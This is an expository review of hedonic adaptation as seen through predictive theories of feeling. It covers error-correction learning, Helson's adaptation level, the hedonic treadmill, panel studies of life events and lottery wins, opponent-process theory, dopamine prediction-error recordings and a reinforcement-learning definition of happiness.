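# Hedonic adaptation in predictive theories of feeling

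## What hedonic adaptation is and how an expectation can cancel a reward

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an affective response while its cause persists. An employee gets a pay rise, enjoys it for some months, and a few years later feels about as she did before, though she still receives the extra money every month. Feelings about bad events also fade. Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, give the example of a man who despairs when his partner leaves him but a year later rarely thinks about her, and feels only a twinge when he does. The strongest version of the idea, that people gradually return to their usual level of happiness whatever happens to them, is called the hedonic treadmill.

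Predictive theories hold that a reward feels good when it is better than expected. Experience raises the expectation, so the same reward no longer exceeds it and the pleasure fades.

The evidence that people adapt to a pay rise is mixed, so the example is an illustration and not a settled fact. Diriwächter and Shvartsman (2016), in *The anticipation and adaptation effects of intra- and interpersonal wage changes*, found that job satisfaction was already higher a year before a rise took effect. This fits an explanation based on forecasts, since a rise is good news before it is paid. Four years after the rise, the effect was smaller but still present. According to the University of Basel's announcement of the journal version, *Wage increases do not have a persistent effect on job satisfaction* (2018), which cites almost 33,500 observations from a German panel survey, the effect is nearly gone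 within four years. But Kaiser (2020), in *People do not adapt*, found no adaptation of life satisfaction to household income in German data from 1984 to 2015 or British data from 1996 to 2017. Job satisfaction and life satisfaction are different measures, so both results may be right.

Affect is feeling in general, from a flash of annoyance to a mood that lasts for weeks, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, treat affect as a line with a neutral point in the middle, so every feeling has a direction and a distance from that point. The neutral point is different from a person's baseline, which is the average level to which she returns. According to *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, most people's baseline lies on the happy side of neutral,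 and people differ both in their baselines and in how fast they adapt. Someone with a baseline above neutral can adapt completely and still feel good most of the time.

### Reward, error, feeling and report

Suppose the employee expected a raise of 150 euros a month and gets 200. The reward is the 200 euros, and the reward prediction error is the reward minus what she predicted, or 50 euros. Her feeling is the pleasure she has on reading the payslip, and her report is the 8 she ticks when a survey asks how satisfied she is. A researcher sees the reward and the report, and has to infer the prediction error and the feeling.

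Happiness ratings are a less reliable guide to feeling than they seem. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) discuss scale norming, in which an event changes how people use a rating scale as well as how they feel. If a group of paralysed people and a control group both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, the paralysed group may have recovered emotionally. But its members may instead be comparing themselves with other paralysed people, or with their own despair just after the accident, in which case the ratings overstate the adaptation.

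Behaviour provides a partial check. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1995 experiment in which injured veterans held a finger in water at 48 degrees Celsius. Veterans with severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call the sensation painful and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 4.7 and 27 seconds for those with lighter injuries. That looks like a real difference in pain, although the severely injured may also have had different ideas about how much pain a person should tolerate.

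The idea that prediction errors produce feelings is a hypothesis, and it does not follow from the mathematics of learning. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated learning agents with separate terms for the reward from the task, reward minus expectation, and reward minus an aspiration level. They assumed that an agent's momentary happiness equals a weighted sum of these terms, which they acknowledge is simplistic.

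### The error-correction rule

The simplest rule for learning an expectation is this:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the expectation moves, as a fraction of each error. Psychologists call the rule the Rescorla–Wagner model and still use it. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), for instance, uses it to describe how people learn to predict from a "like" or "dislike" cue how much they will enjoy the music that follows. In that version, the learning rate depends on the size of the errors.

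Take a reward that has always been 0, jumps to 10 and stays there, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Step | Reward | Expectation before | Error | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.66 | 1.34 | 8.93 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.86 | 0.14 | 9.88 |

Each error is 0.8 times the one before, so the error halves about every three steps. If feeling follows the error, the pleasure has almost disappeared by step 20, even though the reward is as large as it was at the start.

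The errors add up to 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50, however long the reward lasts. Under the rule, each error equals the change in expectation divided by the learning rate, so the errors over any period sum to the total change in expectation divided by the learning rate. A slower learner therefore accumulates a larger total from the same rise, reaching 200 at a learning rate of 0.05. If the reward later drops back to 0 for good, a fully adapted agent has errors of −10, −8, −6.4 and so on, which sum to −50 and exactly cancel the earlier total.

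The University of Basel announcement favours small, regular wage increases over rare large ones of the same total value. The rule alone doesn't justify this preference, because ten rises of 1 also produce errors that sum to 50, spread over a longer time. Small rises would have an advantage only under some further assumption, such as that doubling the error less than doubles the feeling.

Older work on adaptation uses the same arithmetic without the word "prediction". In Frederick and Loewenstein's model, the level that feels neutral moves each period by a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the latest experience. In their example, the fraction is 0.5 and the experience might be a salesman's daily encyclopedia sales. He is used to selling 3, so when he sells 5 on Tuesday, he feels +2. After he sells 12 on Wednesday and 4 on Thursday, his neutral level is 6, so selling 5 on Friday feels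 like −1.

Frederick and Loewenstein also point out that the model omits the pleasure or pain an experience gives when it is exactly as good as usual. An average pizza still tastes good, while an average exam mark mostly does not thrill anyone. They suggest adding a constant for this feeling. With a constant of 3, the feeling in the table would start at 13 and settle at 3. Expectation would then cancel only the pleasure of the improvement, and the baseline would be above the neutral point.

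Feelings can fade for reasons other than changed expectations. People may stop attending to the event. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people adapt once they have made sense of an event, and that if a tornado surprises two people equally, the one who finds it easier to explain will react less. People may also become desensitised, so that all their responses of a certain kind grow weaker. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this from a shift in the neutral level using the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. If his neutral level has shifted, the cell no longer makes him miserable but he cares a good deal about moving to a nine-foot one, whereas if he has become desensitised, he is indifferent to the larger cell too. A theory based on changing expectations requires him to stay sensitive to the difference.

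### Predictive processing

Error correction for reward concerns a single quantity, and predictive processing extends the principle to all sensory input. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) describes the brain as holding a layered model of the causes of its input. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and passes upwards only the mismatch, called the prediction error, which then corrects the prediction.

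How far an error moves a prediction depends on precision, which is the confidence the brain gives a signal, formally the inverse of the signal's variance. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain that confident predictions are hard to change, while precise evidence shifts predictions easily. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty in both the evidence and the prediction is normally distributed, the learning rate is the precision of the evidence divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the evidence has precision 1 and the prediction has precision 4, the learning rate is 1/5, as in the table.

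Free energy measures how badly the model fits the input, and the whole system keeps it low. The surprise of an input is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Computing surprise exactly would usually require summing over every possible cause of the input. Free energy is easier to compute and is never less than the surprise, so an agent that lowers free energy lowers an upper bound on surprise.

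*Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes two ways the brain can reduce free energy. It can update its expectations, or it can act to make its input match them, which is called active inference. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the room is cold, or shut the window.

"Prediction error" means somewhat different things in the two bodies of theory. A reward prediction error has a sign, and a positive one is good for the agent because it received more reward than it expected. A perceptual error is only a mismatch. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that, as a result, successful prediction goes with positive affect in perception experiments, while people's happiness rises after positive errors in gambling tasks. A theorist who claims that feeling follows prediction error therefore has to specify which kind of error.

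### Learned forecasts and prior preferences

A prediction can work as a goal if action can make it come true. The body "expects" a temperature of about 37 degrees, so when it cools, it shivers instead of getting used to 35. Active inference calls such expectations prior preferences. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that the value of an outcome in this framework is the logarithm of its prior probability, so wanting an outcome is mathematically the same as giving it a high prior probability.

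A learned forecast is an expectation that experience revises, such as the sum an employee expects on her payslip. Experience revises a prior preference little or not at all. According to *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, circumstantial goals may change, while those tied to survival, such as being full and not starving, are probably hardwired. A hardwired preference has a learning rate of zero, so learning does not shrink a two-degree gap between the preferred and actual temperature, even after a hundred hours. An expected salary can start as a forecast and become something closer to a preference when the employee regards it as the least she ought to earn.

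The distinction answers a puzzle that Gershman and Daw raised in 2012. If people seek what they expect, should someone who has known only poverty turn down a winning lottery ticket? Van de Cruys replies that such a person holds many expectations at once, and still expects to be well fed despite a life in poverty.

Yon and colleagues doubt that one kind of state can serve as both belief and desire. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent that her hand is at her side and that she wants it on the mug, and a single prediction cannot hold both. Raising the precision of the goal does not help, because it lowers the weight of the evidence about where the hand is, but people monitor their movements as they make them. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive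 Processing*, defend the framework by giving certain predictions, which they call "first priors", priority over the rest. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defends it by arguing that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary. For adaptation, this dispute matters less than whether experience revises the expectation, and how fast.

### Change-based and level-based accounts

On a change-based account, valence tracks prediction error or its rate of change. The simplest such account equates feeling with the reward prediction error, which gives values of 10, 8 and 6.4 in the example. Van de Cruys proposes a version for predictive processing in general, in which a feeling is pleasant while prediction error falls and unpleasant while it rises. He borrows an analogy with travel, in which the size of the error is the distance still to go and valence is the speed. A hungry person who is eating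 feels good although still hungry, and the pleasure ends when no error is left to reduce.

On a level-based account, valence tracks how good the present state is, whether or not the agent expected it. Hilpert and colleagues have built a mainly level-based model. Their agent feels good at its goal and bad in proportion to its distance from it, and the prospect of success makes it feel better. An agent that wants to throw a six starts at −5, rises to about −4.83 on learning that it may throw a die, and reaches +1 if the six comes up. Under the formula, the +1 does not fade as long as the agent stays at the goal. The underlying theory lets people change their goals, so adaptation can still happen that way, but not through learning to predict the outcome.

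Feeling can also be modeled as the prediction error plus a weighted expectation. With a weight of 0, the feeling in the example fades to nothing. With a weight of 1, the expectation cancels out, as *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* notes for mood models that weight expectation and prediction error equally, and the feeling stays at 10. With a weight of 0.5, the feeling starts at 10 and settles at 5. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses the same form to describe what an agent pursues, with the temporal-difference error, which also counts changes in expected future reward, as the prediction error. Once the agent's value estimate is perfect, the expected error is zero and only the weighted value remains, which Gershman connects to hedonic adaptation.

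The accounts differ most over steady states. A change-based account explains fading without an extra mechanism, but it cannot easily explain why a toothache that is exactly as bad today as yesterday still hurts. Van de Cruys argues that tissue damage never becomes an expected state at every level of the brain's model, which explains why the error persists. But a constant error has a rate of change of zero, so by his own definition of valence it should feel like nothing. A level-based account easily explains the toothache but needs a further mechanism to explain why the pay rise stops pleasing.

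Must every agent that learns to predict its rewards drift back to a baseline, or only one whose feelings follow its prediction errors and whose expectations can all change? Could a designer remove the adaptation, by fixing the expectation or changing the weights, and still have an agent that feels better in some states than in others?

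## 1947 to the 2020s: the treadmill theory and what studies of life events found

The idea that people drift back to a baseline grew out of research on colour vision. Harry Helson, an American psychologist, studied how the eye adapts to light, and in papers of 1947 and 1948 he published a general form of his theory, called adaptation-level theory. The adaptation level is the stimulus that a person finds neutral. A suitcase feels heavy to her if it is above her adaptation level for weight, and light if it is below. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the theory's path from vision research into general psychology and then into economics.

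The level depends on what she has lifted before. As Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain, Helson took it to be a weighted geometric mean of all past stimuli:

log(adaptation level) = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

Here the x's are the past stimuli, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose an employee got a bonus of 100 euros in each of four years and 3,200 euros in a fifth, and every year counts equally. The ordinary mean is 720 euros, but the geometric mean is 200, because it averages ratios, so a single very large value raises it less. If the theory holds for bonuses, a sixth bonus of 200 euros should feel neither good nor bad.

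Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory makes a different prediction for the same bonus. It holds that people judge a new stimulus by where it falls between the best and worst they have known, and by how many past stimuli it is better than. The 200 euros should disappoint because they are near the bottom of a range from 100 to 3,200, but they should also please because they are more than four of the five earlier bonuses. The resulting feeling depends on how much weight each comparison gets. An agent that stores only an average of its past rewards could not make either comparison.

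Helson's average is closely related to the error-correction rule. Applying that rule repeatedly gives a weighted mean of past rewards. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Recent rewards count most, so adaptation is quick. Adaptation is very slow if all rewards have equal weight. After twenty years of rewards at 0 and a jump to 10, an equally weighted mean reaches 0.48 after one year and 5 after twenty, so half the pleasure would remain two decades later. How fast people adapt therefore depends on the weights, which researchers have to estimate from data.

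### The hedonic treadmill

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied adaptation-level theory to happiness in 1971. On their account, a person feels pleasure when an experience exceeds her adaptation level and displeasure when it falls short, and each experience then shifts that level towards it. They also held that people make more than one kind of comparison. For example, a person judges her salary against what she used to earn, how the rest of her life is going, and what her co-workers earn.

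The treadmill follows if feeling is the reward minus an average of past rewards. Someone whose rewards fluctuate around a steady level will feel neutral on average, whether the rewards are large or small. Pleasure lasts only while rewards keep rising. With a learning rate of 0.2 and rewards that grow by 1 at every step, the adaptation level eventually trails the reward by 1/0.2 = 5, so the person feels +5 until the growth stops, after which the feeling fades to zero.

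The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), asks why anyone would keep running if they could step off the treadmill and be just as happy. By this arithmetic he isn't quite right, because a runner who stepped off would lose her +5, though nothing more.

In Brickman and Campbell's theory, a low adaptation level makes almost everything pleasant, so they concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". The theory also implies that no policy can make a population happier for long. Richard Easterlin's 1974 finding that national happiness stayed flat while incomes rose seemed to confirm this.

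### Lottery winners and accident victims

In the best-known test, *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 paralysed accident victims. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The researchers had expected ordinary pleasures to seem duller by contrast with the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys to fade through habituation. The winners did take significantly less pleasure than the controls in mundane events.

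Many psychologists remembered the study as showing that all three groups were about equally happy. Replication Index traces this reading to an influential 1984 review by Ed Diener, who later helped to correct it. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon used the 1978 figures to calculate that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference.

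Another weakness of the result for the winners is the small sample. With 22 people in each group, a study will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so a finding of "not significantly happier" would be likely even if winning had helped quite a lot.

The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that the researchers measured each group only once. Nobody knows how happy the winners or the accident victims were beforehand, and people who buy lottery tickets or have serious accidents may already differ from their neighbours. A single measurement also can't show whether someone's happiness fell a long way and recovered or never fell far. The accident victims' ratings were above the midpoint of the scale and higher than the researchers thought people might expect, but, as Diener and colleagues point out, such a surprise is evidence about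 onlookers' forecasts, not about adaptation.

### A rival mechanism that needs no expectation

Feelings could also fade without any change in what a person expects. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) proposed that the nervous system automatically opposes strong feelings. A stimulus sets off a primary reaction, the a-process, which starts and stops quickly. This triggers an opposite reaction, the b-process, which builds up slowly and outlasts the stimulus. The person feels the difference between the two. Repetition strengthens the b-process but barely changes the a-process, so the feeling weakens.

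Suppose a pleasure sets off an a-process of strength 10, and the b-process climbs to 4. The person feels 10 at first, then 6 while the pleasure lasts, then −4 when it stops, which gradually fades. After many repetitions, the b-process might climb to 9 and get there sooner. The person would then feel about 1 during the pleasure and −9 after it.

Solomon and Corbit's clearest data are heart-rate recordings from dogs that received repeated electric shocks:

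| | First shocks | After several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| During the shock | up to 150 beats a minute above baseline | little or no rise |
| Just after it | often 20 to 30 beats below baseline | sometimes more than 50 beats below |
| Time to recover | up to 30–60 seconds | up to 2–5 minutes |

They describe the same pattern in parachutists, who are terrified on their first jump and stunned after landing, but after many jumps are only tense in the air and then exhilarated for hours. With opiates, the pleasure comes first. With repeated use, the rush disappears and the misery of withdrawal becomes deeper and lasts longer.

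Solomon and Corbit argue that the growing after-reaction rules out simple contrast. If people only compared the present with the moment before, the after-reaction would be strongest in the early trials, when the feeling just before it is strongest. But this argument does not rule out a learned expectation, because learning to expect a reward also makes its loss feel worse with repetition. At a learning rate of 0.2, an agent that loses a reward of 10 has an error of −2 if the loss comes after one step and −9.88 if it comes after twenty.

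A better test would give two people the same pleasure for the same length of time but tell only one of them when it will end. If the after-reaction comes from a mistaken forecast, the person who was warned should feel little at the end, because she has already taken the ending into account. If it comes from a b process, both should feel equally bad. The opposite test would be to promise a pleasure and not deliver it, which disappoints someone who expected it but sets off no a process for a b process to oppose.

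Morphine withdrawal looks like an opponent process by this standard. Solomon and Corbit note that a person who receives repeated doses "does not have to know anything" to suffer when the doses stop. Familiar cues complicate the test because, in Solomon and Corbit's theory, a cue that has often accompanied the b process can come to trigger it. The test would therefore need a new warning, given in words.

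One experiment that Solomon and Corbit cite fits both their theory and a predictive one. Rescorla and LoLordo (1965) trained dogs to avoid shocks and used the rate of avoidance responses as a measure of fear. When a danger signal came on and went off again without a shock, the rate dropped below its usual level and took 30 to 45 seconds to recover. When a safety signal went off, the rate rose back to its usual level but not above it. Solomon and Corbit explain the asymmetry by saying that a b process has no opponent of its own. A predictive theory can explain it by what the dog expected, since the missing shock was better than expected, while a safety signal that ends on time is neither better nor worse than expected.

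The two mechanisms may well operate together, with opponent processes more important for drugs and shocks, and expectations more important for wages. In adaptation-level theory, the neutral level moves until a lasting stimulus feels neutral, whereas in opponent-process theory the neutral level stays fixed and the feeling can level off while still far from neutral.

### Following people before and after an event

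From the early 2000s, researchers could use panel surveys, in which the same people answer questions every year. The German Socio-Economic Panel has recorded life satisfaction since 1984. Many participants marry, lose a job or lose a partner during the survey, so researchers can compare their ratings before and after these events.

Data on marriage gave the treadmill theory some support. In the German data that Diener and colleagues review, people became more satisfied around the time they married and then, on average, returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. But the changes varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation almost as large as that of people's baselines. Those who reacted most strongly to marrying tended to be above their old baseline many years later.

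Even the average result may be misleading. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas that matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married group's satisfaction returned to its earlier level, while the single group's fell over the same years. Marriage may therefore have had a lasting benefit that researchers mistook for adaptation because they assumed satisfaction would have stayed level without it. In *Subjective Wellbeing*, a summary of his chapter, Schimmack of Replication Index also argues that earlier research looked at the wrong event. A wedding may raise satisfaction only for a while, but having a stable partner appears to raise it permanently.

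Widowed people recovered almost completely, but this took about eight years. The reviews disagree about divorce. Diener and colleagues count it among the events with long-lasting effects, while Luhmann and Intelisano, drawing on a 2012 meta-analysis, conclude that people adapt to it within a few years on average.

Unemployment is the hardest case for the treadmill theory. According to Replication Index, people's satisfaction stays low while they are out of work and recovers when they find a job. If they had adapted to unemployment, a new job should have temporarily raised their satisfaction above its old level, just as a fully adapted agent has a positive error when its reward returns. The studies don't find this rise. Annual surveys could miss one that lasted only a few weeks, but they would detect the recovery during unemployment that the theory also predicts. Diener and colleagues thought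 that unemployment lowered satisfaction even after people found new work. Later studies with better controls did not replicate this, and Schimmack thinks any lasting effect is small and mostly reflects lost income.

Disability also has lasting effects. Diener and colleagues report that Richard Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. People with a certified disability of 100 per cent ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level of satisfaction and showed very little sign of adapting. Many of them were old, however, and Schimmack points out that their health may have kept getting worse, which would have left them little chance to adapt.

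Schimmack finds a 2014 study by Bogart more informative. People born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one, even decades after they acquired it. The study is cross-sectional, so it has the same weakness as the 1978 study. Still, someone who has used a wheelchair for thirty years can accurately predict what her day will be like. If she remains less satisfied than someone born with the same disability, she is probably not comparing her life with a forecast. Schimmack suggests that she compares it with an ideal she formed before the injury, which is closer to a prior preference.

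The most puzzling result comes from a randomised experiment by Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, which gave prefabricated houses to very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay who had been living in shacks made of materials such as cardboard and tin. According to Replication Index, the families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed so, but the rise in their satisfaction with their quality of life disappeared within about 28 months.

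Schimmack argues that people stop noticing their house, so they don't think of it when a survey asks about life as a whole, though they can still judge it well when asked about housing. If so, the effect on the general rating fades because the families pay less attention to the house, and their expectations of it need not have changed.

### Winning money

Lotteries are close to an experiment because chance decides which players win. In *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, Gardner and Oswald followed a random sample of Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years later, compared with people who had won nothing or very little, the winners' mental wellbeing had improved by 1.4 points on the General Health Questionnaire, a standard set of questions about psychological distress.

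Results from Germany also point to a delay. A 2008 analysis of 198 winners by Oswald and Winkelmann, listed in the World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings*, compared people who won about 31,500 euros on average with people who won about 1,700. After six and eighteen months, the large winners' life satisfaction had, if anything, fallen by about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale relative to the small winners'. It rose only in the third year, though the exact timing is uncertain because the sample was so small. Oswald and Winkelmann's later analysis of German panel data, *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, found that winning made people more satisfied with their income.

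The strongest evidence from lotteries comes from Sweden. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

A simple forecasting account predicts neither a delayed gain nor a permanent one. A lottery win is most surprising on the day of the draw, so the pleasure should be greatest then and fade as the winner gets used to being rich. The money might still lead to later improvements, such as paying off a debt or leaving a bad job, each with its own small surprise. These could explain a gain in the third year, but are unlikely to explain one that hasn't shrunk after ten.

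### Where people return to

In the treadmill theory of 1971, everyone returns to the neutral point. Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the theory, the first of which was to drop this claim. About three quarters of the samples in one review reported more positive than negative feeling, and in a World Values Survey 80 per cent of respondents called themselves very or quite happy.

Their second revision was that baselines differ between people, partly because of inborn temperament. Researchers often call the baseline a set point, a term David Lykken and Auke Tellegen introduced in 1996. From data on twins, Lykken and Tellegen estimated that genes explain about 80 per cent of the differences in the stable part of wellbeing, and they speculated that people might be no more able to become happier than to grow taller. But the stable part accounts for only about half of the variation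 in wellbeing. For wellbeing at a given time, Luhmann and Intelisano put the average heritability at 30 to 40 per cent. A heritable baseline can also move, since genes may set a range and circumstances determine the level within it.

The third revision was that one person has several baselines. For example, positive and negative feelings can both decline as people get older. The fourth was that baselines change. Over 17 years in the German panel, 24 per cent of respondents finished significantly above or below the level of their first five years, and 9 per cent moved by about two standard deviations or more. The last was that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event, as their varied responses to marriage show.

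Current models keep Helson's moving level and add a separate baseline. In the simulation in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, an agent used to 100 euros a month whose income rises to 120 is happier until its adaptation level reaches 120. Its happiness then returns to its own set point, usually above neutral, rather than to zero. When the agents also compared their incomes with their neighbours', many no longer returned fully to their set points after an economic shock. This result comes from simulated agents, but it shows that adaptation can be incomplete even when someone adjusts fully to their own past.

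Most panel studies measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement, and only a few measured feelings. Robert Cummins argues that the body keeps mood within a narrow, biologically determined range and that only very strong challenges push it out, usually for a limited time. Bruce Headey, who once defended a similar view, now holds that wellbeing can change permanently, but his data are on life satisfaction. Luhmann and Intelisano suggest that both may be right, Cummins about mood and Headey about life satisfaction. The Swedish lottery study fits this suggestion, since it found smaller effects on happiness than on life satisfaction. This leaves theories of valence with an awkward gap in the evidence, because the best evidence against complete adaptation concerns life satisfaction.

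### Do feelings recover, or only the ratings?

Someone whose circumstances change may use the rating scale differently even though their feelings stay the same. Frederick and Loewenstein call this problem scale norming, and S. S. Stevens raised a version of it against Helson in 1958. People will call a mouse large and an elephant small without seeing the mouse as the bigger animal. Similarly, a man who has lifted heavy crates all week may call a suitcase "light" because he now uses the word differently, even though the suitcase feels the same to him as before.

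Because scale norming exaggerates adaptation, the objection casts doubt on findings that widows recover and that people return to baseline after marriage. It does not explain away the lasting low ratings after unemployment or disability, which count against the treadmill theory. If unemployed people have lowered their standards and still give low ratings, they feel at least as bad as the ratings indicate.

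The housing experiment partly answers this objection. If the families had just begun to use the numbers more sparingly, both ratings should have fallen. They might have raised their standards for life in general but not for housing, though housing was what had changed most for them.

National differences in life satisfaction are also hard to explain if people judge their lives only against their surroundings. Around 2000, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia. Some of the differences come from how people use the scale. Replication Index notes that East Asian respondents tend to avoid the ends and Latin Americans tend to choose the top. But immigrants' ratings move towards the average of their new country, which suggests that living conditions matter too.

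Researchers can also ask about particular moments. Sprangers and Schwartz (2008), in *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, contrast a patient's general belief that her life is very good despite chemotherapy with her memory that she felt lousy yesterday. They recommend methods that prompt people during the day or have them reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. These reports depend less on a person's general view of her life, although she still has to choose a number to rate how she felt.

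Physiological measures don't rely on ratings, so changes in how a subject interprets a rating scale can't affect them. In Solomon and Corbit's data, the dogs' hearts stopped racing and their shrieking changed to whining. Heart rate measures arousal better than valence, but together with the change in behaviour, it is good evidence that at least some adaptation is real.

### What a predictive theory has to explain

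Learning to predict events can explain why the pleasure of marrying fades, but it can't by itself explain why unemployed people stay dissatisfied. After a year without work, a person is no longer surprised to be out of a job, so her prediction error is close to zero, yet she is still dissatisfied. To account for this, the theory needs either a term for how good her situation is or an expectation that persists despite a year of contrary experience.

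A predictive theory also has to specify in advance which events involve prior preferences and which involve learned forecasts. Calling the job a prior preference and the wedding a learned forecast fits the results, but someone could have chosen those labels after seeing them. Testing the theory properly would require an independent measure of what people expect, which most of the large panel studies lack. Differences in how fast people learn could explain why one widow recovers in two years and another in ten, but not why some people end up permanently happier after marrying and others permanently less happy.

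Prediction errors that average zero would leave people at the neutral point, so they don't explain why most people's baseline is above it. Modellers of momentary mood add a constant to the equation, which describes the higher baseline but doesn't explain it. The constant might come from temperament, from a steady flow of small pleasures that never become fully predictable, or from the value of the person's situation itself. How she would feel if her circumstances got permanently worse depends on which of these is the source.

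## 1990 to 2015: happiness as the error in predicting reward

Helson's adaptation level and the error-correction rule both compare a reward with earlier rewards, so neither explains why news of a future reward makes people happy. An employee who learns in March that her pay will double from April is delighted in March, although that month's payslip is exactly what she expected. A theory that explains her delight must include an expectation about her whole future and a measure of how much that expectation has just improved.

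### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out such a measure in the 1980s. Their field, reinforcement learning, studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent keeps a value estimate, a forecast of all future reward, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it 0.9 times as much, the one after that 0.81 times, and so on.

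An agent could check this forecast by waiting until all the rewards had arrived, but that might take its whole life. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. If the agent's forecasts are correct, then

value now = average of (next reward + discount factor × value afterwards)

and the agent can compare the two sides after a single step. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + discount factor × new value estimate − old value estimate

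The agent then adds the learning rate times this error to its old estimate, much as in the simpler rule, but the error now includes the change in the forecast. The employee's letter in March raises her new value estimate, so her error is positive before she receives any extra pay.

### The dopamine recordings

The idea came from engineering, but it also matched some puzzling recordings from monkeys' brains. Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected the two in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). Schultz had recorded single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain regions involved in motivation. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey touched a lever and received a drop of fruit juice.

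At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training they fired at the light, and the juice no longer set off any burst. When the juice failed to come, their firing fell well below its usual rate at exactly the time it was due. The temporal-difference error does the same. If the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting, the errors are:

| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
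|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice comes | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = +10 |
| After training, juice comes | 0 + 10 − 0 = +10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 0 + 10 − 0 = +10 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The monkeys' expectations included the time of the reward as well as its size. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than usual, the burst came back. When the juice was late, the neurons also dipped at the usual time. They didn't dip when it was early, which is what one would expect if the monkeys had stopped waiting.

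Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists two dozen monkey studies in which brief dopamine responses reflect reward prediction errors. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found that firing rose after unexpected rewards and fell when expected ones did not come, and that both changes shrank as the rats learned. The effect was clearer in the group than in single cells. Of 44 neurons, 13 showed a significant change when rewards were better than expected and 7 when they were worse.

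But dopamine tracks how well things are going only imperfectly. In the monkeys, puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the bursts that juice did, and very few neurons responded to signs of something unpleasant. According to *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward*, some dopamine neurons in rats, unlike the rest, fire more when an expected reward is missing, which seems to help the rat switch to looking for the next one. The signal also occurs when there is no reward to predict. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and their dopamine response to the second cue faded. When the experimenters swapped the second cues of two such pairs, the response returned, although the rats were no better or worse off.

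Schultz and colleagues treated the signal as a means of learning and choosing actions. Their recordings of neurons and hand movements could not show whether the monkeys enjoyed the juice less once they could predict it.

### Happiness as the temporal-difference error

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) went further and defined happiness as the error in predicting reward. On their definition, an agent's happiness at each step is the reward it receives plus the discounted new value estimate, minus the old value estimate. The agent is happy if the result is positive and unhappy if it is negative. They deliberately left aside whether the agent experiences anything. They wanted a quantity that depends only on what the agent knows, keeps its meaning when the units of reward change, and fits what people report.

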